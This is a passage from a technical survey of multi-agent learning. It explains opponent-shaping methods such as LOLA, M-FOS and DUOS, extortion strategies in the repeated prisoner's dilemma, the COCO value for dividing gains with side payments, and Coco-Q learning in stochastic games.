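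"Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" also tests LOLA agents in the Coin Game, a sequential social dilemma on a small grid. An agent earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its actions.

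LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, which is often wrong, so two LOLA agents misjudge each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped in return. This can be disastrous in the game of chicken, where two players drive towards each other and each prefers that the other swerve. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), pairs of LOLA agents averaged about −86 in a version with a payoff of −100 for a crash.

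*Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* reports that LOLA often fails to learn reciprocity with neural networks, partly because two networks that behave identically can produce different updates. *LOQA* (2024) reviews several attempts to fix LOLA, including COLA, which tries to remove the false assumption about the partner, and a blend of LOLA with a variant that has better convergence guarantees.

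### Shaping over many updates

Lu and colleagues replaced LOLA's formula with a second layer of reinforcement learning. Their method, M-FOS, treats the partner's whole learning process as a "meta-game" in which each step is an entire episode of the underlying game. At each step, the agent chooses its next policy, the partner updates by whatever rule it uses, and the two play an episode. The agent's return from that episode is its reward for the step. A standard algorithm trains the agent to maximise its total reward over 100 episodes.

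An M-FOS agent doesn't need to know the partner's learning rule or payoffs, and it can plan for many of the partner's updates instead of one. It still observes the partner's current policy in the prisoner's dilemma, but in the Coin Game it sees only what happened in earlier play.

Lu and colleagues used the same payoffs as Foerster and colleagues and found these averages per round:

| Agent and partner | Agent's payoff | Partner's payoff |
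|---|---|---|
| **Naive and naive** | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| **LOLA and naive** | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| **LOLA and LOLA** | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| **M-FOS and naive** | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| **M-FOS and M-FOS** | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS earns far more than it would from mutual cooperation, while the naive learner earns less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. M-FOS first plays tit-for-tat until its partner cooperates. It then alternates between outright defection and a policy that still rewards cooperation a little. The naive learner adjusts in small steps, too slowly to keep up with these switches.

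Two M-FOS agents end up close to tit-for-tat, but this depends on a training schedule in which they begin by training only against naive learners and gradually switch to training against each other. Without the schedule, they would be two independent learners in the meta-game, and the outcome would depend on where they start, as it usually does for such learners. *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) likewise describes M-FOS agents as commonly exploiting naive learners when trained against them and learning to reciprocate when trained against each other.

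It is less clear whether M-FOS can exploit LOLA. Foerster and colleagues had found that a LOLA agent gained nothing against ordinary LOLA by anticipating a LOLA update instead of a naive one. Lu and colleagues report that M-FOS earned −0.73 and LOLA −2.09 when they trained M-FOS with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and mutates the most successful agents. But when they trained M-FOS with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard policy-gradient method, both sides earned about −1.03.

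### Extortion

William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the partner does. An extortionate strategy uses this to make the player's gain over the mutual defection payoff a fixed multiple of the partner's, while making it worthwhile for the partner to cooperate.

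Return to the payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, and suppose an agent wants to gain twice as much as its partner above the 1 that each gets from mutual defection. It can do so by cooperating with these probabilities:

- 0.8 after both cooperated;
- 0.1 after it cooperated and the partner defected;
- 0.6 after it defected and the partner cooperated;
- 0 after both defected.

The agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome is 1 if it has just cooperated, or 0 if it has just defected, plus an adjustment. The adjustment is 0.1 × (the agent's gain over 1 − twice the partner's gain over 1). After mutual cooperation, for example, the probability is 1 + 0.1 × (2 − 4) = 0.8. In a long game, the adjustments must average out to zero, since the agent's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall for ever. The agent's average gain must therefore be exactly twice the partner's.

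| How often the partner cooperates | Agent's average payoff | Partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Never** | 1 | 1 |
| **Half the time, at random** | 2.47 | 1.74 |
| **Always** | 3.5 | 2.25 |

A partner that follows its own payoff gradient ends up always cooperating and gets 2.25 per round, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. Refusing to cooperate would lower the partner's payoff by 1.25 per round, but it would lower the extortionate agent's by 2.5. Lu and colleagues note that a partner could in principle overcome extortion by punishing it, if it understood that the other agent might change its policy in response.

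M-FOS learned a strategy of this kind by itself. When Lu and colleagues trained it against a partner that always played an almost optimal reply to its next policy, the two agents' payoffs lay close to a straight line that favoured M-FOS, whose payoff averaged −0.71.

### From mutual extortion to cooperation

If both agents used the fixed extortion strategy above, each would demand twice the other's gain. Both demands can be met only if neither agent gains anything, so they would end in mutual defection. The argument that extortion can lead to cooperation therefore requires agents that extort but can also be influenced by extortion.

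Weis and colleagues take such an argument from earlier work by Alexander Meulemans and others. Against a naive learner, extortion yields a higher payoff than constant defection, so an agent that can shape its partner has a reason to stop always defecting. When two such agents meet, each rewards the other for cooperating more, and both respond by becoming more cooperative. In a population containing both naive learners and shapers, an agent learns to extort by playing against naive learners, then shifts from extortion to cooperation as it meets other shapers.

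Weis and colleagues argue that one agent can be both a naive learner and a shaper of other agents' learning. If it has to deal with many different partners, it will learn to work out whom it is facing and adapt during a game. This adaptation, called in-context learning, changes the agent's behaviour but not its network's parameters. It makes the agent behave like a naive learner within each game, and so open to extortion. Training updates the parameters more slowly, between games, and these updates can teach the agent to shape how others adapt.

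This is their explanation for why agents cooperated when they played half of their 100-round games against other learners and half against random fixed strategies. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The agents were small recurrent neural networks. Each fixed strategy had five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

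Weis and colleagues trained some agents with a standard actor–critic method. They trained others with a new method in which a network learns to predict actions, observations and rewards, simulates 15 rounds ahead, and favours the moves that turn out better. Across 10 random seeds, both methods led to cooperation between learning agents.

To check the mechanism, they took it apart into three steps, here with the predictive agents:

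1. They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner's strategy and approach the best reply within a single game.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it, pushing it into cooperating while taking a larger share of the payoff.
3. They let two of these extortionate agents train against each other. Each made the other more cooperative during a game, and further training reinforced the change until both cooperated.

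The actor–critic agents showed the same pattern less reliably. In the second step they earned about 1.25 per round, more than the reward for mutual cooperation, with a strategy that looked more irregular than simple extortion. In the third step they moved towards cooperation at first, but in some of the five runs they fell back into mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

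The two experiments mentioned earlier that ended in mutual defection fit this account. One had no fixed strategies among the partners. The other kept the same mixture of partners but gave agents a description of their partner at the start, either a fixed strategy's five probabilities or a signal that the partner was another learner. The second experiment is more informative because it shows that meeting some partners that happen to reciprocate is not enough to produce cooperation.

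This demonstration covers only the two-player prisoner's dilemma. Weis and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models could learn to cooperate in the same way, since they already learn in context and train on varied data, but did not test any. The games also had a fixed length of 100 rounds. Weis and colleagues consider this long enough for small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but a more capable agent might learn to defect in the last rounds, and cooperation could then break down in earlier rounds too.

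### A learned update rule

An agent in a real market would rarely know its partner's policy or payoffs. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to act as an update rule that works without this information, a method they call DUOS.

After each match of 20 rounds, the rule reads a summary of what the agent has just experienced. For the start of the match and for each of the four possible previous outcomes, the summary contains:

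- how often the situation came up;
- how often the partner then cooperated;
- the agent's own current probability of cooperating;
- the agent's average reward.

The rule also takes the agent's payoff table as input and keeps a memory of earlier matches. It outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's tendency to cooperate in each situation. It never receives the partner's policy, payoffs or learning rule.

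Lee and colleagues trained the rule to maximise the agent's return over simulated lifetimes of 100 matches, each beginning with a random policy. At first, 40% of the training weight went to lifetimes against a copy of the agent, 40% to naive learners, and 10% each to partners that almost always cooperated and to partners that almost always defected.

In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0, DUOS exploited a naive learner. By the last of 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 93% of rounds and DUOS in 16%. Over the whole lifetime, DUOS averaged 3.96 per round and the naive learner 0.90, less than it would have earned by always defecting. To test whether DUOS was shaping its partner, Lee and colleagues replayed these lifetimes with DUOS's final policy held fixed from the first match. The naive learner then cooperated in 14% of rounds by the end, so its earlier cooperation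 had come from the way DUOS changed its policy.

DUOS had the highest average score of nine methods in the prisoner's dilemma tournament, 2.18 per round, although it earned less than its partner in six of its eight pairings. Exploiting the naive learner contributed a good deal to that score, but DUOS would still have come first without it, with about 1.93. It also ranked first on average among the four methods that played all five games in the study. The individual results were more mixed:

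| Game | DUOS's rank | How Lee and colleagues trained the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1st of 9 | On this game |
| **Matching pennies (zero-sum)** | 2nd of 7 | On this game |
| **Chicken** | 3rd of 7 | On the prisoner's dilemma |
| **Stag hunt** | 5th of 7 | On the prisoner's dilemma |
| **Coin Game** | 3rd of 5 | On this game, with a simpler form of rule |

In the Coin Game, the learned rule was almost identical to an ordinary policy-gradient update, so DUOS did not shape its partner there. The comparison also omits two published methods, LOQA and Advantage Alignment, because Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the results originally reported for them. Advantage Alignment is a shaping method that researchers have also applied to language models.

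Two copies of DUOS cooperated in 93% of rounds in the prisoner's dilemma, and almost always by the end. But when two copies met during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of their payoffs, so the training was not purely selfish. Exploiting a copy brought no advantage, because payoffs of 5 and 0 counted as 2.5 for each, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation.

A developer whose agents will often meet each other might well train them on the average payoff, because in a symmetric game this is also what one copy can expect to earn if both must use the same rule. But results from such training don't show that separately trained agents, each rewarded only for its own payoff, would learn to cooperate. The two M-FOS agents described above are better evidence on that question, since each trained on its own reward.

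Lee and colleagues also trained DUOS against exploiters. In each of six rounds, they trained a new opponent to earn as much as possible against the current version of DUOS, and let it see DUOS's policy before choosing its own. They then continued training DUOS against a mixture that included these opponents. They measured the exploiter's advantage as how much more a newly trained exploiter earned against DUOS than a simple reference strategy did. In matching pennies, this advantage fell from 0.376 to 0.144. In the prisoner's dilemma, it went from 0.106 to 0.078, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with five training runs.

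### Reciprocity by design

Another approach is to build reciprocity into the agent instead of relying on it to emerge. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained a cooperative policy and a defecting policy for each player, then built an agent that switches between them according to how its partner behaves. This extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes many moves.

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, developed a version that can learn both policies while playing. The agent learns a value Q(s, a, b) for its own action a and the partner's action b in state s, together with a model that predicts the partner's reply b̂(a). Its cooperative policy maximises

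Q(s, a, b) + α Q(s, b̂(a), a).

The second term estimates how good the outcome is for the partner by using the agent's own value function with the two players' roles swapped, so the agent doesn't need to see the partner's rewards. The defecting policy subtracts a term of the same form, which makes it actively hostile. The agent starts with the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of how much the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have done. If the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for a set number of steps and then tries cooperation again.

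The switching is essential. In a prisoner's dilemma where exploiting a cooperator earns 4, an agent that used only the cooperative policy earned 0.7 per round against a PPO learner, which earned 3.7. With switching, the two earned a combined 5.99 per round out of a possible 6. They must have cooperated almost all the time, because one-sided exploitation gives only a combined 4. Two PPO learners playing each other earned a combined 2. The result was the same whether Morri and colleagues had trained the two policies beforehand or the agent learned them during play.

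The benefit was smaller in CleanUp-Lite, a game in which apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning earns no reward. Agents can also temporarily disable each other with a beam. The switching agent used the beam much more than agents that played copies of themselves. Total reward averaged 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the purely cooperative one, compared with 14 for two PPO learners, but these differences are within the variation between runs. Punishing a partner may achieve little when agents mainly need to coordinate.

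Foerster and colleagues object that methods like Lerer and Peysakhovich's build cooperation in by hand, which limits how widely they apply. A similar objection applies to reciprocal Q-augmentation. Morri and colleagues emphasise that it leaves the agent's reward unchanged, but its cooperative policy still gives weight to the partner's estimated payoff. The method shows that a suitably designed agent can teach a selfish learner to cooperate, but not that two selfish learners would learn to cooperate by themselves. That may be good enough for someone who wants cooperation. The designer decides what counts as cooperation and when to punish, whereas a shaping agent may find that extortion yields a higher payoff.

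### Shaping as exploitation

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) presents SHAPER, a simplified form of M-FOS, and defines shaping as acting to manipulate how another player learns. This definition does not require the other player to benefit. Foerster and colleagues call LOLA a way to exploit a naive learner, and Lu and colleagues suggest that future versions of M-FOS could shape trading models and recommendation systems.

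Lu and colleagues' Coin Game results don't support the claim in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that M-FOS guides a naive PPO learner towards "socially optimal cooperation". The M-FOS agent earned about 44 and its PPO partner about −25, whereas two PPO learners earned about 4 each. The M-FOS agent and its partner earned roughly 20 in total, less than half of what two M-FOS agents earned together.

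Shaping can leave even a naive partner better off. In Lu and colleagues' tournament, a naive learner earned −1.52 against LOLA, compared with −1.98 against another naive learner. In the tournament run by Lee and colleagues, a LOLA agent that estimated its partner's policy earned 2.90 per round and the naive learner 2.60, not far from the payoff for full cooperation. The same naive learner earned much less against methods that plan further ahead, with 1.08 against M-FOS and 0.90 against DUOS.

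Another reply is that exploitation gives the victim a reason to start shaping too, after which both agents cooperate. When a naive learner facing a LOLA agent adopts LOLA itself, its payoff rises from −1.52 to −1.09 and its partner's rises from −1.30 to −1.09. A naive learner facing an M-FOS agent would also gain by switching to M-FOS, from −2.14 to −1.01, but its partner would drop from −0.51 to −1.01, so an M-FOS agent does best if its partner remains naive. This reply also works only if the victim notices the exploitation and can change how it learns.

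Two agents that anticipate their partner's learning may still fail to cooperate if they use different methods. In Lee and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma tournament, M-FOS and SHAPER earned 1.42 and 1.35 per round against each other, little more than the 1 each would get if both always defected. Both had trained only against naive learners. This result is consistent with the mutual extortion argument, which holds that agents that have learned to extort must also train against each other before they cooperate.

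## How does the COCO value divide the gains of a two-player game?

The agents described so far could influence each other only through their moves. If two players can also sign a binding agreement and pay each other, they can escape a social dilemma directly by choosing the actions with the highest total payoff and dividing that total with a payment. It is harder to decide who should pay and how much.

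Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that games with contracts and voluntary commitments, like repeated games, have large sets of Nash equilibria, so contracts alone don't determine how the players divide the gains. They propose the cooperative-competitive value, or COCO value, to choose a single division.

### The formula

Let A be the table of player 1's payoffs and B the table of player 2's. Any two-player game is the sum of two simpler games:

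(A, B) = ((A + B)/2, (A + B)/2) + ((A − B)/2, (B − A)/2).

The COCO value splits a game with payoff matrices A for player 1 and B for player 2 into two games. The first is a team game, in which both players receive the average of their original payoffs and so want the same outcome. The second is a zero-sum game, in which each player receives half the difference between their own payoff and the other's. Let M be the highest entry in (A + B)/2, and let v be player 1's minimax value in the zero-sum game, where player 1's payoffs are (A − B)/2. The COCO value is M + v for player 1 and M − v for player 2.

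The players carry out only the solution to the team game. The competitive game is hypothetical, and its value affects only the size of the payment.

In Kalai and Kalai's main example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport, where daily demand is 40 hot dogs, and a beach, where it is 100. If they choose the same place, they split its demand equally. Vendor 1 makes $1 on each hot dog and vendor 2 makes $2. In each cell below, vendor 1's payoff comes first.

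| Vendor 1, vendor 2 | Profits | Team game | Competitive game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Airport, airport** | 20, 40 | 30, 30 | −10, 10 |
| **Airport, beach** | 40, 200 | 120, 120 | −80, 80 |
| **Beach, airport** | 100, 80 | 90, 90 | 10, −10 |
| **Beach, beach** | 50, 100 | 75, 75 | −25, 25 |

Without an agreement, both vendors go to the beach, because each earns more there whatever the other does. They make 50 and 100.

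The best outcome of the team game is 120 each, with vendor 1 at the airport and vendor 2 at the beach. In the competitive game, vendor 1 also does better at the beach whatever vendor 2 does, and vendor 2's best reply is to go there too. The competitive value is therefore −25 for vendor 1 and 25 for vendor 2, and the COCO value is

(120, 120) + (−25, 25) = (95, 145).

Vendor 1 earns 40 at the airport, so vendor 2 pays it 55 to bring its total to 95. A payment of 80 would have given each vendor 120, but the competitive value lowers the payment by 25. Each vendor ends up with 45 more than it would have without the agreement.

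In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 1, 5 and 0, the highest average payoff is 3 and the competitive value is 0, so the COCO value is 3 for each player and no payment is needed. Nor is a payment needed in any other symmetric game where the best joint outcome gives both players the same payoff.

### Where the competitive game comes from

The formula has its roots in a bargaining theory that John Nash published in 1953. Each player first commits to a threat, an action to take if negotiations fail. The players then choose the outcome with the highest total and split the gain over the threat outcome equally. If the threats would give them π₁ and π₂, and the highest total is s, player 1 receives

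π₁ + (s − π₁ − π₂)/2 = s/2 + (π₁ − π₂)/2.

In *Cooperative strategic games*, Kohlberg and Neyman (2021) explain that only the difference between the threat payoffs matters. Player 1 chooses a threat to maximize π₁ − π₂ and player 2 chooses one to minimize it, as if they were playing the competitive game. The vendors would both threaten to go to the beach. Kohlberg and Neyman credit the simple formula to Lloyd Shapley's 1984 work and say that Kalai and Kalai discovered it independently.

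A threat improves a player's position only through this difference, so what the threatening player would lose by carrying it out counts as well. Suppose only player 1 has a choice, and one option gives both players 2. If the other option gives player 1 the same 2 but player 2 nothing, the COCO value is (3, 1), because player 1 could hurt player 2 without losing anything. If that option also lowers player 1's payoff, and by more than it lowers player 2's, the COCO value is (2, 2). An older approach, which Kalai and Kalai trace to Robert Aumann, uses only what each player can guarantee alone, and gives (3, 1) in both cases.

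Howard Raiffa, and later Ehud Kalai with Robert Rosenthal, proposed other solutions for players who can threaten each other. These solutions generally differ from Nash's because they use different rules for dividing gains. For example, Nash's rule maximises the product of the two players' gains, while an egalitarian rule maximises the smaller gain.

Nash's rule and the egalitarian rule give different results in the vendors' game. Suppose the vendors can make binding agreements but can't pay each other, and that both will go to the beach if they fail to agree. The best they can do is take separate places and decide at random who gets the beach. Under Nash's rule, each gets it half the time, and their average payoffs are 70 and 140. Under the egalitarian rule, the averages are about 77 and 127.

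Kalai and Kalai (2011) explain in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that with side payments, the efficient outcomes lie on a line with slope −1, since every dollar one player gives up goes to the other. On such a line, all of these rules agree and give the players equal gains, so the vendors gain 45 each. Reinhard Selten derived the same value in 1960 from axioms for games in which players move in sequence.

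### The axioms

Kalai and Kalai also justify the value without mentioning threats. They prove that it is the only rule that satisfies these axioms when both players know the whole game:

- The players' values add up to the highest total they can earn.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoff in every cell adds the same constant to that player's value.
- A player who earns more than the other in every cell has at least as high a value (payoff dominance).
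- Losing an action never raises a player's value.
- Adding or removing an action that only duplicates a mixture of the player's other actions changes neither value.

To show that no other rule satisfies the axioms, we start with any rule that does. We subtract each player's COCO value from all their payoffs, so that the new game's COCO value is (0, 0). The highest total payoff is now 0, so the rule's values for the two players add up to 0. We only need to show that player 1's value is at least 0, because the same argument applies to player 2.

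1. Give player 2 a new action that pays both players 0 whatever player 1 does. The highest total is still 0. Player 2's value cannot fall, so player 1's cannot rise.
2. The competitive value is 0, so player 1 has a strategy, possibly a random mixture, that earns at least as much as player 2 gets against every action. Add this strategy as a single action, then remove all of player 1's other actions. Again, player 1's value cannot rise.
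3. Player 1 now earns at least as much as player 2 in every cell, so payoff dominance gives player 1 at least as high a value. (If some payoffs are equal, the proof first adds a tiny bonus to player 1's.) The new action keeps the highest total at 0, so player 1's value is at least 0.

Neither change to the game could raise player 1's value, so it must have been at least 0 before them too.

Nash equilibrium violates the axiom about losing actions. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, two neighbours share a lawn. If exactly one of them waters it, that neighbour gets 1 and the other gets 5. Otherwise both get 0. The COCO value is 3 each, so one waters and the other pays 2. If neighbour 2's sprinkler breaks, neighbour 1 will water the lawn even without payment, and the equilibrium payoffs are 1 and 5. Each neighbour would therefore have a reason to break their own sprinkler before the other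 does. Under the COCO value, neither gains by doing this, because the value is still 3 each after a sprinkler breaks.

Kalai and Kalai concede that this division seems less fair if neighbour 1 owns the lawn and neighbour 2 merely enjoys looking at it. A demand for payment would look odd in that case. But the payoff table could be the same, so a rule that uses only the payoffs cannot distinguish the two cases.

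Payoff dominance also rules out unequal weights. Suppose player 1 can choose only between a payoff of 1 for each player and a payoff of 0 for each. A version of the formula that starts by giving player 1 three quarters of the total would give player 1 a payoff of 1.5 and player 2 a payoff of 0.5, although their payoffs are equal in both outcomes of the original game. An arbitrator might have a reason to favour one player, but it would have to come from outside the payoff table.

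### When the players know different things

Kalai and Kalai extend the value to players with private information. The team part assumes that the players share everything they know, and the competitive part assumes that they share nothing. An added axiom is that having less information never raises a player's value.

Suppose the demand at the beach is 200 on sunny days and zero on cloudy days, which are equally likely. The COCO value then depends on which vendors know the weather in advance:

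| | Vendor 2 doesn't know | Vendor 2 knows |
|---|---|---|
| **Vendor 1 doesn't know** | 95, 145 | 85, 175 |
| **Vendor 1 knows** | 115, 145 | 100, 160 |

If only vendor 1 knows the forecast, sharing it lets the vendors earn a total of 440 on sunny days and 80 on cloudy ones, an average of 130 each. In the competitive game, vendor 1 goes to the beach only when it is sunny and vendor 2 always goes there, which gives vendor 1 an average of −15. Vendor 1 therefore receives 130 − 15 = 115 and vendor 2 receives 130 + 15 = 145, so vendor 1 keeps the whole 20 that the forecast adds to the total. If only vendor 2 knows the forecast, the total rises by the same amount, but vendor 2 gains 30 and vendor 1 loses 10. One player's information can therefore make the other worse off even when they cooperate fully.

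A simple contract achieves this division if the vendors sign it before anyone sees a forecast. They split their total profits equally, and vendor 1 pays vendor 2 a fixed 15. Neither vendor can change the fixed payment, so each wants the total to be as high as possible, and vendor 1 has no reason to lie about the weather. Kalai and Kalai prove that a contract of this kind works for every finite two-player game if the players can observe the payoffs they earned. Someone must also know the probabilities in advance to calculate the fixed payment.

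Players find it harder to reach an agreement once they have their private information. In Kalai and Kalai's protocol for this case, each player submits a sealed report of what they know and the action they would take without an agreement. If both agree to take part, they open the reports and choose the best joint actions. Each then receives half the actual total payoff, plus half the difference between what they and the other player would have earned from the sealed actions.

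This protocol doesn't require anyone to know the probabilities, but the players must be able to work out afterwards what they would have earned from actions they didn't take. That is realistic if payoffs depend on the weather or market prices, but not if they depend on hidden effort or private tastes.

Even if the players can observe all of this, they may not take part. Either player can decline and force the original game, so it is an equilibrium for both to decline and play any Nash equilibrium of that game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both can decline and defect. But taking part, submitting defection as the sealed action and then cooperating is at least as good for each player as any other strategy, whatever the other player does. Once both have agreed to take part, cooperating always raises half the total payoff, which is 3 if both cooperate, 2.5 if one does and 1 if neither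 does.

*On the Values of Bayesian Cooperative Games with Sidepayments* (Salamanca, 2018) gives an example of how the COCO value can fail when players can't verify private information. A seller has an item that is equally likely to be low quality, worth 1 to the seller and 2 to the buyer, or high quality, worth 5 to the seller and 6 to the buyer. A sale always creates a gain of 1, which the COCO value splits equally by setting a price of 1.50 for a low-quality item and 5.50 for a high-quality one. If the buyer can't check the quality even after the sale, a seller with a low-quality item will claim it is high quality and charge 5.50.

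Salamanca compares this with a solution by the economist Roger Myerson, which allows only agreements that make honesty worthwhile. Under that solution, the seller of a good item sells it only one time in ten, for 6, and the average total gain falls from 1 to 0.55. Salamanca proves that Myerson's solution and the COCO value give the same average payoffs if the players can verify the private information.

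### Binding agreements and a common currency

The vendors also need some way to enforce their agreement. If vendor 2 pays the 55 in the morning, vendor 1 can take the money and go to the beach anyway, for a total of 105 instead of 95. If vendor 2 is supposed to pay in the evening, vendor 2 can keep the money and end up with 200 instead of 145.

Repeated play can enforce the COCO division without a court. Suppose that after any cheating, both vendors go to the beach every day from then on. They will then keep to the agreement if their discount factor is at least 10/55, or about 0.18, when payment is made in the morning, and at least 0.55 when it is made in the evening. But sufficiently patient vendors could sustain any other daily payment between 10 and 100 in the same way, so repetition doesn't select the COCO division.

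Transferable utility is a restrictive assumption. Players must be able to transfer payoff to each other one for one, which requires a common unit and enough of it to make the payments. They must also care only about the expected amount. If one player dislikes risk more than the other, a good agreement would shift risk between them as well as money. Kalai and Kalai note that the older solutions differ again in such games, so extending the COCO value to them would mean choosing between conflicting axioms.

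Learning agents may not even have a common unit for their payoffs. Doubling all of an agent's rewards leaves its best policies unchanged but changes the COCO value, because the formula adds and subtracts the two agents' payoffs. If the rewards are points on arbitrary scales and the agents have nothing to trade, there is no correct exchange rate between them.

Nash's solution for bargaining without transferable utility avoids this problem, because rescaling one player's payoffs rescales that player's result but leaves the agreement unchanged. *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025) connects the two approaches by introducing a similar decomposition for bargaining solutions. It shows that Nash's is the only solution that both keeps the agreement unchanged under rescaling and satisfies an axiom based on the decomposition.

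### A recommendation, not a forecast

Kalai and Kalai intend their value mainly for an arbitrator, or for players who want to arbitrate for themselves. They write that their paper "does not attempt to provide a descriptive interpretation" of it. But they suggest that a fair division could help players settle on one equilibrium among many, and they call for experiments on which axioms people violate most.

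*Cooperative Equilibrium* (Rong and Halpern, 2014) develops a related concept meant to predict behaviour. It looks for outcomes that give each player at least the most they could get if the other player always made a best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best reply is always to defect, which leaves a player with at most 1, so mutual cooperation qualifies. Mutual defection also qualifies, but Rong and Halpern select the outcome that exceeds this standard by the largest margin for both players, which is mutual cooperation. When side payments are allowed, the axioms for their solution differ from those for the COCO value in only one respect.

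Some of their evidence comes from the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each claim between $2 and $100. If the claims match, both players receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower claim, plus $2 for the player who made it and minus $2 for the other. The only Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2. When researchers asked members of the Game Theory Society to submit strategies, 37 of the 51 who replied claimed $90 or more, and only 3 claimed $2.

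This is good evidence against Nash equilibrium as a prediction, but little support for the COCO value. The players could not sign contracts or pay each other. The game is also symmetric, so any efficient rule that treats the players alike would give them $100 each. A proper test of the competitive part would need an asymmetric game, such as the vendors' game, with payments allowed.

Agents that cannot make payments may be unable to reach the COCO value. In the vendors' game, no combination of locations, even a randomized one, gives them 95 and 145. Two naive learners would both go to the beach and earn 50 and 100.

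Learning agents can also fail to reach the COCO value when it requires no payment. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 3 each, but two naive learners usually end up defecting. Comparing the agents' payoffs with the COCO value is still useful, because it shows separately how much they lost by not cooperating and how unequally they divided what they earned. For example, when the learned update rule DUOS exploited a naive learner, the two earned a total of 4.86 out of a possible 6, and their payoffs differed by 3.06, although neither player has a competitive advantage in this game.

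## Can agents learn COCO values in stochastic games?

The COCO value described so far applies to a game that two players play once. In a stochastic game, a player may give up a reward now so that the other can earn one many rounds later. To set a fair payment, the players need to know how much each state is worth to each of them in the long run. Two agents can learn this with a variant of Q-learning if they can see each other's rewards. The value has two reasonable extensions to three or more agents, and they can give different answers.

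### A one-shot game in every state

Suppose the players already knew V_i(s′), the value of each possible next state s′ to each player i. The current state s would then be an ordinary one-shot game, known as a stage game. If the players chose joint action a, player i's payoff would be

Q_i(s, a) = R_i(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V_i(s′),

where R_i is the expected reward and the sum runs over next states. Applying a solution concept to this stage game gives the values of s itself:

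V(s) = Solve[Q₁(s, ·), …, Q_n(s, ·)].

Together, the two lines are the generalised Bellman equation. With one agent, "Solve" is simply the maximum, as in ordinary Q-learning. With several, a learning algorithm keeps a Q value for every joint action and makes the update

Q_i(s, a) ← Q_i(s, a) + α [r_i + γ V_i(s′) − Q_i(s, a)].

The main algorithms differ in how they solve the stage game:

| Algorithm | Value it computes in each state | When it converges |
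|---|---|---|
| **Minimax-Q** | The most an agent can guarantee against a hostile opponent | In two-player zero-sum games |
| **Friend-or-foe-Q** | The agent's best payoff if "friends" help it and "foes" oppose it | Always, but the result may not be an equilibrium if the labels are wrong |
| **Nash-Q** | Payoffs in a Nash equilibrium | Under restrictive conditions |
| **Correlated-Q** | Payoffs in a correlated equilibrium, where a mediator recommends actions and nobody gains by disobeying | No general guarantee |
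| **Coco-Q** | The COCO value | In all two-player games |

Minimax values suit this kind of learning because small errors in the Q values cause only small errors in the result. If every entry in a table is off by at most d, the table's minimax value is also off by at most d. Discounting reduces the error to at most γd at the next step, so errors shrink toward zero.

Nash equilibrium payoffs can instead change sharply when a game's payoffs change slightly. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 3 and mutual defection gives each player 1, while a lone defector gets 3 + ε and a lone cooperator gets 1 − ε. The only equilibrium is mutual defection if ε is slightly above 0, and mutual cooperation if ε is slightly below 0. A tiny error in the payoffs can therefore change each player's value from 3 to 1. Other stage games have several equilibria, so Nash-Q needs a rule for choosing among them.

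In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) prove that Nash Q-learning converges if every stage game that arises during learning meets certain conditions. In one of their two grid games, learning consistently converged even though the stage games violated these conditions. But in *Quick Polytope Approximation of all Correlated Equilibria in Stochastic Games*, MacDermed, Narayan and colleagues cite a 2005 proof that methods based on value functions are insufficient for general-sum stochastic games.

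### Why Coco-Q converges

Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013), in *Coco-Q*, avoided the problem by using the COCO value instead of an equilibrium. The values that enter the update are

V₁(s) = ½ max[Q₁ + Q₂] + ½ minimax[Q₁ − Q₂],

V₂(s) = ½ max[Q₁ + Q₂] − ½ minimax[Q₁ − Q₂],

where the maximum is over joint actions in state s, and the minimax is player 1's value in the zero-sum game with payoffs Q₁ − Q₂. In the example with ε, the COCO value is 3 for each player whether ε is slightly positive or slightly negative.

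Adding and subtracting the two equations shows why learning converges. The sum V₁ + V₂ is the maximum of Q₁ + Q₂, so it satisfies the Bellman equation of a single agent that controls both players and collects both rewards. The difference V₁ − V₂ is the minimax value of Q₁ − Q₂, so it satisfies the equation of a zero-sum stochastic game in which player 1 receives r₁ − r₂. Chen and colleagues point out that these two problems are independent and that each has exactly one solution. Player 1's value is half the sum plus half the difference, and player 2's is half the sum minus half the difference.

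In the fishery from the first section, the fleets are symmetric, so the difference is 0 in both states. With γ = 0.9, each fleet's value is 30 when the ground is rich and 27.6 when it is depleted, and neither fleet pays the other.

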